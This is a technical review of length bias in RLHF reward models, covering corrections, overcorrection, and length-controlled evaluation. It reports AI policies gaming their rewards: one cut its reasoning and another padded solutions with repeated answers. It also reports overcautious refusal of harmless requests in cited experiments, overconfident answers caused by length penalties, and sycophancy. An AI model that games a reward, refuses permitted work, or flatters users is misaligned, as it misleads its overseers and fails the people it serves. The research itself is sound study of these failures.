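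They measured how often a reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, first with the concise correct answer and then with the verbose one. If padding doesn't affect the score, the two rates should be the same. They tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era.

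All five models had a statistically significant length bias, but not in the same direction. The DeBERTa model picked concise correct answers over incorrect ones no more often than chance, but usually picked the correct answer when it was verbose, so it was responding mostly to length. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. In some pairs, a wrong answer scored higher because the correct one was too long.

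The verbose answers were about 290 words longer than the incorrect ones. If a reward model scores a correct solution 2 points above an incorrect one before any length penalty, a penalty of 0.7 points per 100 words is enough to reverse its choice. Preferring a concise correct answer to a padded one is not a mistake, since a reader may well do the same. Preferring an incorrect answer to a padded correct one is a mistake, provided the language model didn't introduce errors while expanding the solution.

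Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to the newer models' training data, which their developers curated to remove a preference for verbose answers. This is plausible, and Lamparth and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, also consider the result a likely case of overcorrection. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation, because the newer models differ from the DeBERTa model in many other ways. Three of the newer models also share a training pipeline, so they are not independent examples. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the curation.

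The experiment also measures the penalty for padding, not for completeness. A reward model that penalizes every extra word would also undervalue the warning about the thorn, but one that can detect filler might not. Lukassen and colleagues found similar results in current AI judges, which also penalized padded answers.

### Removing the length direction

Fein and colleagues tested a remedy that works for bias in either direction and requires no retraining. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h. A final linear layer multiplies these by a list of weights, w, and adds the results to get the score, w·h.

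1. Average h over the verbose correct answers and again over the concise correct answers.
2. Subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length one. This gives p, the direction in which verbose answers differ from concise ones.
3. For any new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p, then compute the score as usual.

In symbols, step 3 replaces h with h − (p·h)p. The score becomes

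w·h − (p·h)(w·p)

Here p·h measures how far the answer lies in the verbose direction, and w·p is the number of points the final layer gives for each unit of it. The correction lowers the scores of verbose answers if the model rewards verbosity (w·p is positive) and raises them if the model penalizes it (w·p is negative). A fixed penalty per token always lowers the scores of longer answers, so it would worsen the newer reward models' bias against verbosity.

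In the math test, the procedure significantly reduced the gap between verbose and concise answers for both the DeBERTa model and the newer ones, without lowering accuracy on concise answers. It also worked on data other than the pairs used to find p, and did not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard reward model test.

Lamparth and colleagues later tested the method with best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the best of several sampled answers. Selected answers improved for four of the five reward models, a fairly good result for such a simple correction, but quality fell in at least one setting.

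The method's main limitation, shared by all rewriting experiments, is that the direction p represents length alone only if the verbose and concise answers differ in nothing else. School math is a good place to find p because elaboration adds little to a correct solution. With pairs like the cyclist's complete and short answers, p would include the value of the missing step, and removing p would take away credit for content.

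### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains on an overcorrected reward, which the reward-model tests don't show. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of chatbot requests, with a linear penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They did four training runs for each of three values of λ, using one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested.

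| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

In TriviaQA, the policy answers factual questions in its own words and states a probability that each answer is right. Calibration error is the typical gap between those probabilities and the actual success rate. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

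There was also little length bias to correct. Without the penalty, training lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens. One reason may be that the researchers cut off answers at 256 tokens during training, which limited how much the answers could grow. Another may be that the reward model's developers had already curated its data to remove a length preference. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens was probably much larger than any bias the reward model still had.

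Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not certain, but I think" takes about 10 tokens, which reduces the score by 0.8 points at λ = 8. The reward model may also have discouraged hedging. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt.

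Lamparth and colleagues therefore classify the result as bias substitution. The penalty reduced length but increased another unwanted feature, unwarranted confidence. They reserve "overcorrection" for cases where quality falls without such a shift. The two can overlap. When a policy can't answer reliably, a statement of uncertainty is arguably part of a complete response, and a penalty strong enough to suppress that statement removes credit for useful content.

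The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 spans 29% to 52%, so results varied a lot between runs, and the decline at λ = 4 could be due to chance. Missing details can't easily explain the drop in accuracy, because TriviaQA answers are usually a few words long. Accuracy didn't decline on MMLU, a multiple-choice test answered with a single letter, so the policy probably hadn't lost its general knowledge. The penalty changed how the policy answered factual questions, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how. It also didn't measure whether longer answers became less complete.

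Other penalties have had different side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty in PPO with other models and another reward model. Late in training, the win rate still declined, and the policy refused too many requests. The side effect of a penalty seems to depend on what else the reward model favors. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found five methods or baselines, including balancing and the linear penalty, for which quality fell in at least one setting. For two of the five, the decline appeared only in their own retests.

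### Fewer words for the same content

A length penalty can also leave the content intact but make it harder to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested this in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that turned structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Many of the sentences had two acceptable forms that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong".

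The model earned 1 point for a correct and properly formatted sentence, minus λ points per token. Every phrase in the description had to appear in the sentence, so the model couldn't save tokens by leaving out content. For two correct forms that differ by Δ tokens, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the shorter one by e^(λΔ/β). With β = 0.04 and λ = 0.1, saving one token multiplies the odds by about 12.

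The preference for short forms grew with the penalty. When Clark and colleagues removed the pull toward the original model by setting β to zero, every penalty they tried made the model omit the optional "that" in more than 98% of cases. Without a length penalty, the preference varied from 0% to 100% between runs, so training had no consistent effect on it. People use both forms, and tend to include "that" when the words after it are harder to predict, which helps the reader.

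The habit partly spread to constructions not seen in training. The model also began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so". Only one of four less closely related constructions changed, and only when β was zero. In that case, the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house".

The model still succeeded at its task, so a test of correctness or completeness would not have revealed a problem. "Check tire interior for puncture cause" gives the cyclist the missing step in six words, but a beginner may not realize that this means feeling around for a thorn. Whether such a sentence is overcorrected depends on how much the extra words would help a reader, and Clark and colleagues didn't test human readers. They relied on earlier research that links certain constructions to slower or more difficult reading.

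They also found that nine recent models, including several from Anthropic and OpenAI, used more unusual word combinations than human writers and often chose wording associated with difficult reading. They suggest that one reason may be training for math and code, which rewards correct results rather than clear explanations. The small experiment shows that a length penalty can have this kind of effect, but not that it caused the effect in the larger models. Newer models aren't necessarily harder to read, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of the features associated with difficult reading.

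### When the original bias favors short answers

Most length corrections are meant to stop models from writing too much. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, had to correct the opposite bias. They trained a critic, a network that predicts whether a solution to a math problem will be correct, and used its prediction as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy. The critic gave long solutions much lower scores, and much of this was justified, since accuracy fell from 92% among the shortest tenth of solutions to 14% among the longest. But when two solutions to the same problem were both right or both wrong, the longer one still tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score.

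In an early run without any correction, the policy exploited this bias. Within 100 steps, its solutions were 73% shorter and it had stopped reasoning. Accuracy on competition problems had fallen 17 points by then and 32 points after 230 steps, while the critic's scores rose further above the true success rate. Although a bias in the critic caused this collapse, not a length correction, a reward model overcorrected into favoring short answers gives the policy the same incentive and could cause a similar collapse.

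Li and colleagues compared solutions of different lengths among correct solutions and, separately, among incorrect ones, to measure the bias separately from accuracy. They averaged the two length trends and subtracted the result from the critic's scores. This is much better than subtracting the overall trend, which would also have removed the justified penalty on long, wrong solutions. They then trained four policies with different amounts of the correction. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems. The policy's accuracy was about 21% before this training.

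| Correction applied | Training steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Up to 2,828 tokens | 141 | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Up to 3,558 tokens | 220 | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Full | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

In the two middle rows, the correction stopped growing beyond the stated length. Solutions became longer as the researchers applied more of the correction. With the full correction, accuracy rose well above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained with the true results, then fell below its starting point. By the end, 97% of solutions reached the length limit. Most of the late growth was not useful reasoning, since the average solution stated its own answer 68 times, compared with about twice at the start.

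A single correction could not fit both groups of solutions. In a closely related version, longer correct solutions still scored too low after the subtraction (correlation −0.26), while longer incorrect ones now scored too high (correlation +0.22). A policy could therefore gain by making wrong solutions longer, which may help explain the drift. The runs also ranged from 87 to 257 steps, so the table overstates how precisely the correction determines the change in length.

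Li and colleagues stopped the drift by turning the corrected score into a pass or fail. A solution above a threshold of about 0.52 received 1 point and any other received 0, so making a passing solution longer or shorter couldn't raise its score. Over more than 300 steps, the average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Accuracy across four test sets was 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for training with the true results. In a run that used the threshold without the correction, solutions became 20% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 percentage points. Fitting the correction required 512 solutions that a computer had already marked as right or wrong, and most open-ended questions have no such marking.

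## Why standard tests miss overcorrection

Developers usually check a length correction on a fixed test set of questions with answers that people or other models have already written and labeled. A corrected reward model passes if it still picks the better answer in most pairs and its scores no longer rise with length. But training uses answers that the policy writes, and length may be related to quality differently in those answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, because of this gap, no score computed on a fixed test set is enough to determine in general whether a correction will make the policy better or worse, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

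### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same starting policy, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected one. They ask how the true quality of the answers changed, and whether any irrelevant feature other than length, such as a confident tone, changed too. A feature is irrelevant if it makes no difference to quality once the other features are fixed.

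| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

These labels describe what happens to the policy, whatever the cause.

### One correction, four starting policies

The proof uses an example in which each answer has only three features: length (y₁), confident tone (y₂) and quality (y₃). Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The reward model gives all three features equal weight, although only quality matters:

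true reward = y₃

reward model's score = y₁ + y₂ + y₃

In the test set, the three features are independent and normally distributed. A regression of the score on the features recovers a weight of 1 for length, so the correction subtracts y₁:

corrected score = y₂ + y₃

The correction looks like a clear success on the test set. The corrected score has no correlation with length, and its correlation with true quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71. It ranks the better of two random answers higher 75% of the time, up from 70%.

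The effect on a policy depends on the answers the policy writes before training. Suppose these are also normally distributed, but length has a correlation of ρ₁₂ with confidence and ρ₁₃ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β), up to a constant. Because the features are normally distributed and the score is a weighted sum of them, this shifts their averages and leaves their spread unchanged. Each point of reward per unit of a feature raises that feature's average by 1/β and changes the average of every correlated feature by the correlation divided by β.

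Average quality therefore gets 1/β from the reward for quality and, before the correction, another ρ₁₃/β from the reward for length:

average quality before the correction = (1 + ρ₁₃)/β

average quality after the correction = 1/β

change in quality = −ρ₁₃/β

By the same reasoning, confidence changes by −ρ₁₂/β and length by −1/β. With β = 1, four starting policies give these results:

| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
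|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, correction and test set are the same in every row, so the test-set scores are too. Average length also falls by the same amount in every row, so a developer who trained the policy but measured only the length of its answers couldn't tell the four cases apart.

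In the first row, the policy's longer answers tend to be worse, which could happen if the model rambles on questions it can't answer correctly. Rewarding length made those answers more common, so removing the reward improves quality. In the last row, the longer answers tend to be better, perhaps because they include more useful steps. The length bias was then raising quality by accident, and the correction removes that benefit. A weaker correction would still lower quality, since subtracting only a fraction c of y₁ changes quality by −0.5c.

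Here the policy gets worse even though the correction removes exactly the length bias and leaves the full weight on quality. In the cyclist example, by contrast, the harm came from an excessive penalty that took away credit for the missing step.

The label "bias substitution" can also mislead, because the definition counts a change in either direction. In the third row, the policy becomes less confident, so nothing has replaced length. If ρ₁₂ were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5. That is closer to the result of the penalty-training experiment, where shorter answers came with higher stated confidence.

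### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the test answers come from a different distribution than the starting policy's answers. A developer who samples the test answers from the starting policy and knows β can estimate how the trained policy will behave by weighting each answer by e^(score/β). Lamparth and colleagues note that this estimate is unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes, because the sample contains few of them.

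The comparison also keeps β fixed. Subtracting the length term reduces the standard deviation of the scores on the test set from 1.73 to 1.41, so the corrected reward moves the policy less. A developer might respond by lowering β until the corrected policy has drifted as far from its starting point as the uncorrected one did. The loss of quality in the last row would then shrink from 0.5 to about 0.09, and the loss of 0.25 in the third row would become a gain of 0.25. Much of the harm in this example therefore comes from weaker optimization, but the test set still couldn't show whether the correction helped or hurt quality.

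Ranking accuracy can't detect such changes of scale. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is a separate limitation of ranking accuracy, present even when the starting policy stays the same.

The normal distributions and simple sums only make the algebra easy. In a second example, Lamparth and colleagues added a y₁² term to the score, which makes it rise at both extremes of length. They fitted the correction to two test sets that differed only in average length. The correction lowered true quality by 0.10 when the test answers were about as long as the starting policy's, and raised it by 0.14 when they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Scores fell with length among those shorter answers, so the correction added credit for length instead of subtracting it. Simulations with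 100,000 preference labels gave nearly the same figures.

### How well test scores predict training results

The theorem shows that a test set can mislead, but not how often it does. The evidence from real reward models is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-N selection. In RLHF training, the result also depended on whether the policy and reward model came from the same model lineage, which fits the theorem's point about starting policies.

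*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much it improved the policy. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted this improvement much better.

Lamparth and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N performance and 0.61 with PPO performance. Test scores can therefore help identify a reward model trained on bad labels. They are probably less useful for judging a length correction, which may change accuracy by only a point or two.

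### What evidence would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome from the change in average true quality between the two trained policies, the change in the average of each irrelevant feature, and a list of which features are irrelevant. The proof is short because the definitions of the outcomes use exactly these quantities.

The theorem doesn't make true quality easier to measure. The developer can check the solutions to math problems, but someone still has to decide what a complete answer to the cyclist's question contains. The result also covers only the averages of the features on the list. If a correction made half the answers much more confident and the other half much less confident, the average might not change.

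In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend these checks:

1. Run the original and corrected reward models on the same starting policy, using best-of-N selection or a short training run.
2. Measure the accuracy or quality of the resulting answers with a judge that is independent of the reward model.
3. Measure length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
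4. Repeat the comparison with a starting policy from a different model family.
5. Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction.
6. Fit the correction on more than one source of data, such as human labels and labels from an AI judge.

Confidence is on the list because length penalties discourage hedging. The evidence on sycophancy comes from 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter (95% interval 109 to 140) than answers that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. Disagreeing with someone may take more explanation, so a preference for short answers could also favor agreement.

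This relationship is observational and may not carry over to training. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on who was at fault, whether they sided with the poster wasn't reliably related to the length of the original answer. In the penalty-training experiment, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

ODIN drives the batch correlation between score and length to zero. This is a pooled correlation, computed across answers to all questions in the batch. A within-prompt correlation is computed across answers to the same question, then averaged over questions. Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same question, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one.

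Suppose a reward model gives the cyclist's short and padded answers scores of 0 and 0.3. It scores two answers to another question, about the history of the bicycle, at 3 for 130 words and 3.3 for 160 words. For each question, 30 extra words add 0.3 points. But a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.85 points per 30 words, because the history answers are both longer and higher-scoring. Subtracting that line brings the correlation between length and score across the four answers to zero, but it leaves the padded answer 0.55 points below the short one. The correction turns a mild preference for padding into a stronger penalty on length because it includes the difference between two questions whose answers are never compared with each other.

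In general,

pooled covariance = average covariance within questions + covariance of the questions' averages

A correction that brings the total to zero makes the two terms on the right equal and opposite. If questions with long answers also have high average scores, longer answers to the same question end up with a penalty. If those questions have low average scores, as hard math problems might, longer answers end up with a bonus.

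Fein and colleagues found a case where relying on the pooled correlation between score and length would have led to a correction in the wrong direction. One Skywork reward model penalized padded math solutions, yet its scores had a positive pooled correlation with length on RewardBench 2 (0.27). When they removed the length direction they had found in the math solutions, the correlation rose slightly, to 0.31. A correction that reduced the penalty on padding would therefore look like a failure by the usual standard.

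### Two published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether this problem affects published corrections. They compared two methods on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts a fitted length trend from the scores, and probe removal deletes a length direction inside the reward model. A small language model generated 64 answers to each question, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The questions came from AlpacaEval and GSM8K, and the researchers fitted both corrections on separate questions from the same sources.

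On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, which would pass a standard test. The within-prompt correlations and the quality of the selected answers were less favorable. The length-adjusted win rates below compare answers selected with and without the correction, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After probe removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe removal |
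|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers to the same question. The three Skywork models had previously favored longer ones, while the Allen Institute's model had already favored shorter ones and now did so more strongly. The average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward rose from 0.103 to 0.116, even though the pooled correlation had almost disappeared.

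On GSM8K, calibration erred in the other direction, leaving all five models favoring longer solutions. The average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096. This is expected if hard problems have long solutions and low scores, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. The share of selected solutions that were correct fell from 62.1% to 61.2% on average, mostly because the Allen Institute's model dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%. With probe removal, the average rose to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model.

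The within-prompt correlation doesn't reliably predict quality either. The smallest Skywork model had the strongest bias toward short answers after calibration, yet its selected answers improved slightly. With probe removal, the Allen Institute's model had almost no length correlation, but its selected answers worsened more than in any other case. The correlation shows whether selection favors long or short answers, but developers still have to check whether the selected answers are better.

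A standard test would hardly have detected these differences. When Fein and colleagues applied probe removal to the same reward models, using a direction found in math solutions, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They had decided to accept any loss smaller than 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. That margin is reasonable for ruling out serious damage, but it is too wide to detect most of the changes in the table.

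The comparison between the two methods is somewhat uneven. Some of the researchers who ran it had also developed probe removal. They fitted probe removal to long and short answers to the same question, while calibration used the pooled trend. They also kept calibration at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues had suggested adjusting it. Calibration changed win rates only slightly, leaving them within 1.8 points of 50%, and best-of-N selection is only a rough substitute for training. The length adjustment in the win rate is also imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which changing only the length requested from a model moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

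The mismatch between the two correlations doesn't depend on these choices. Developers can address it by subtracting each question's average score and average length before fitting the correction, so that differences between questions don't affect the fit.

### Thirty published methods

In their survey of 30 published works, Lamparth and colleagues also looked for the evidence their companion theorem requires. To count as a demonstrated success, a work had to show that answers from a trained policy, or answers selected by the reward model, improved in quality. It also had to name the other irrelevant features that might change and show that they hadn't.

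| Evidence in the work or in later tests of it | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but measurements of other features were missing or incomplete | 12 |
| No measurement isolated the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

None of the 30 met both conditions. The first group includes length-regularized DPO. Park and colleagues described its lower win rates on summaries as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that the drop from about 56% to 45% at one value of β was significant. The last group includes ArmoRM, a reward model that subtracts a predicted verbosity rating from each of its component scores. Its developers reported its accuracy on RewardBench but didn't train a policy with it.

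These criteria are demanding, and a correction that fails them may still work. The twelve works in the middle group show better answers, which is the result most developers care about. The best-of-N re-test wouldn't meet the criteria either, since it measured neither confidence nor sycophancy.

Some tests in the survey can't detect overcorrection. Kim, Oh and Lee, for example, measured one form of accuracy only on pairs in which the shorter answer was the preferred one. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score. Their correction may still have worked, since the trained policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37%.

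A fixed test can reveal a side effect if some of its questions measure the affected behavior. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted a reward model's training pairs to reduce several biases, and accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 points. They traced the drop to pairs whose labels favored a long, helpful answer over a short refusal. With less weight on those pairs, the retrained model tended to score refusals of harmless requests above helpful answers.

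## Comparing answers at equal length

Many of the results above are length-controlled win rates, which are one kind of length-conditioned comparison. Such comparisons judge answers at equal, matched or requested length. Researchers can use a regression to predict the verdict at equal length, match each answer with a reference of similar length, keep only the pairs that happen to be about equally long, or give every model a word limit. All of these methods reduce the advantage of padding, but they differ in what they estimate and in how they treat an extra sentence that the reader needs.

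### Predicting the verdict at equal length

In AlpacaEval, the evaluated model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also serves as the judge, and the raw win rate is its average probability of preferring the evaluated model's answer. Dubois and colleagues corrected this win rate by fitting a logistic regression to the verdicts:

P(judge prefers model m on question x) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

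- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline b.
- In the length term, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient φ measures how much the verdict depends on relative length, and each model has its own.
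- In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of question x for the baseline, estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard. The ψ coefficients measure how a model's results vary with that difficulty.

If the two answers were equally long, ΔL would be zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

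This comparison uses the existing answers and the judge's existing verdicts. The result still behaves like a win rate, because the baseline scores 50% against itself and two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%.

Dubois and colleagues interpret the result as the direct effect of which model wrote the answer, with length as an unwanted mediator.

The main evidence for the correction comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). This suggests that length influenced GPT-4 Turbo's judgments more than it influenced Arena users' votes. It doesn't show that people ignore length, because Arena users also see answers at their actual lengths.

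Dubois and colleagues also asked models to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise, standard, verbose | Length-controlled: concise, standard, verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |

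The correction made the win rates much less sensitive to these prompts. Without it, a developer could raise a model's leaderboard rank by adding one sentence to the prompt. But stability isn't always desirable. If the concise answers left out something useful, they deserved a lower score, and a correction that removed this penalty would also make the win rates look stable.

Researchers still report AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, although the benchmark's baseline and judge date from 2023. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, reports it for a new variant of DPO. Arena-Hard v2, a newer benchmark, includes a length feature in the Bradley-Terry model that turns its judge's verdicts into scores. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), the length feature lowered the proposed training method's score on hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3.

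### What the regression counts as length

A judge who values the warning about the thorn values it directly, so the warning should keep its credit when answers are compared at equal length. But the regression includes no measure of content, so its length coefficient has the omitted-variable problem, and φ includes the value of whatever a model tends to add when it writes more.

Suppose the baseline always gives answers like the cyclist's short one. A new model matches it word for word on half the questions. On the other half, it adds a missing step in 30 extra words and leads by 2.3 points, of which 0.3 are length bias. The raw win rate is 70%, the average of 50% and 91%. Without the length bias it would be 69%. But the regression sees a model that ties when the answers are equally long and wins when its own is longer, so the length term can explain the whole lead. Setting that term to zero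 gives 50%. (If other models also beat the baseline on the same questions, the instruction term may preserve some of the credit.)

Now suppose the model adds a useful step and about 30 words on every question. Its relative length hardly varies, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage. Dubois and colleagues put a weak penalty on large values of φ, which tends to leave the lead in the model term. The length-controlled win rate then stays near 91% and still includes the length bias. The same useful step can therefore get full credit or none, depending on how the model's length varies from question to question.

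The penalty on φ is meant to prevent a form of cheating. A developer could cut nearly all of a model's answers down to a few characters and leave intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lose, but the regression attributes the losses to their length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate without the penalty was 25.9%. The penalty reduced it to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models that hadn't been manipulated. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates of answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, was far more vulnerable. The same trick raised its score by 40.8 points.

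Truncated answers are an extreme case of incompleteness, and the regression partly compensates them for being short. It can also penalize long answers whose extra length is useful. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a low AlpacaEval score for a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences and suggests that the length correction is the likely reason, since the model's answers were about 200 characters longer than the comparison model's. The score alone can't show whether the extra text was padding.

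### References that grow with the answer

Hu and colleagues prefer to make the answers equal in length before the judge sees them. They divide quality into desirability and information mass, the part that grows with length, and their method, AdapAlpaca, follows from this division.

They tested the division by prompting GPT-4 in different ways and comparing the results with its ordinary answers. To test desirability, they kept information mass roughly constant. Answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic won less than half the time, while answers prompted for relevance and sound logic won more than half. Pasting the same answer three times lowered the win rate, as did filling an answer with broad, unrelated details, so the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, did not reward every kind of extra length.

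To test information mass, Hu and colleagues asked for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects verdicts mainly by adding information. This half of the experiment is weaker because they didn't measure whether the detailed answers were also more accurate or relevant.

AdapAlpaca uses five GPT-4 answers to every AlpacaEval question, each written to a different word range. It compares a test answer with the reference from the same range, so an answer of 450 words is compared with a reference of 400 to 600 words. The table shows how the five sets of references did against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which average 364 words.

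| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The judge preferred longer answers except at the top of the length range, where the preference reversed. Hu and colleagues think excessive length made those answers less consistent. The regression worked well for moderate lengths but gave the longest answers a win rate of 36%, although they won 67% of their actual comparisons. Probably few of them could be compared with an ordinary answer of similar length, so the regression had to extrapolate.

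Hu and colleagues also collected votes from 25 people who work in the tech industry. The "enhanced" prompt asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| GPT-4's answers | People, ordinary reference | Length-controlled, AI judge | People, matched reference | AI judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
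| Enhanced | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

They take the large gaps between the first two columns as a sign that length-controlled win rates are unreliable. That comparison isn't quite fair, because people voted on answers of different lengths, while the regression estimates the win rate at equal length. Human votes on matched references are a fairer comparison. They agree closely with the length-controlled rates for detailed answers but differ by more than 9 points for enhanced ones. People still preferred the enhanced answers at similar lengths, which suggests that the regression removed credit for a real improvement. The disagreement can be larger with other models. For concise answers from Llama 3 70B, the length-controlled win rate was 25.7%, but people preferred them to matched references only 7.2% of the time.

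AdapAlpaca also helps show how much of DPO's gain comes from length. In the Tülu 2 models, DPO made the average answer about 80 words longer.

| Model size | DPO's gain, ordinary reference | DPO's gain, matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Most of the gain remains at equal length, so DPO did more than lengthen the answers. Percentage points are a poor scale for this comparison because these models win less than a fifth of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, between half and two thirds of the gain remains, but we can't conclude that the rest was bias.

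### What a matched reference rewards

AdapAlpaca compares longer answers with fuller reference answers. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 200–400-word references are about 1.2 points stronger than those below 200 words, judging by their win rates of 47.3% and 20.7%. Suppose a 190-word answer wins half its comparisons, and the model then adds a 20-word tip that improves it by 0.8 points. At 210 words, the answer is compared with the stronger references, so it loses about 0.4 points overall and its win rate falls to 40%, even though the answer has improved.

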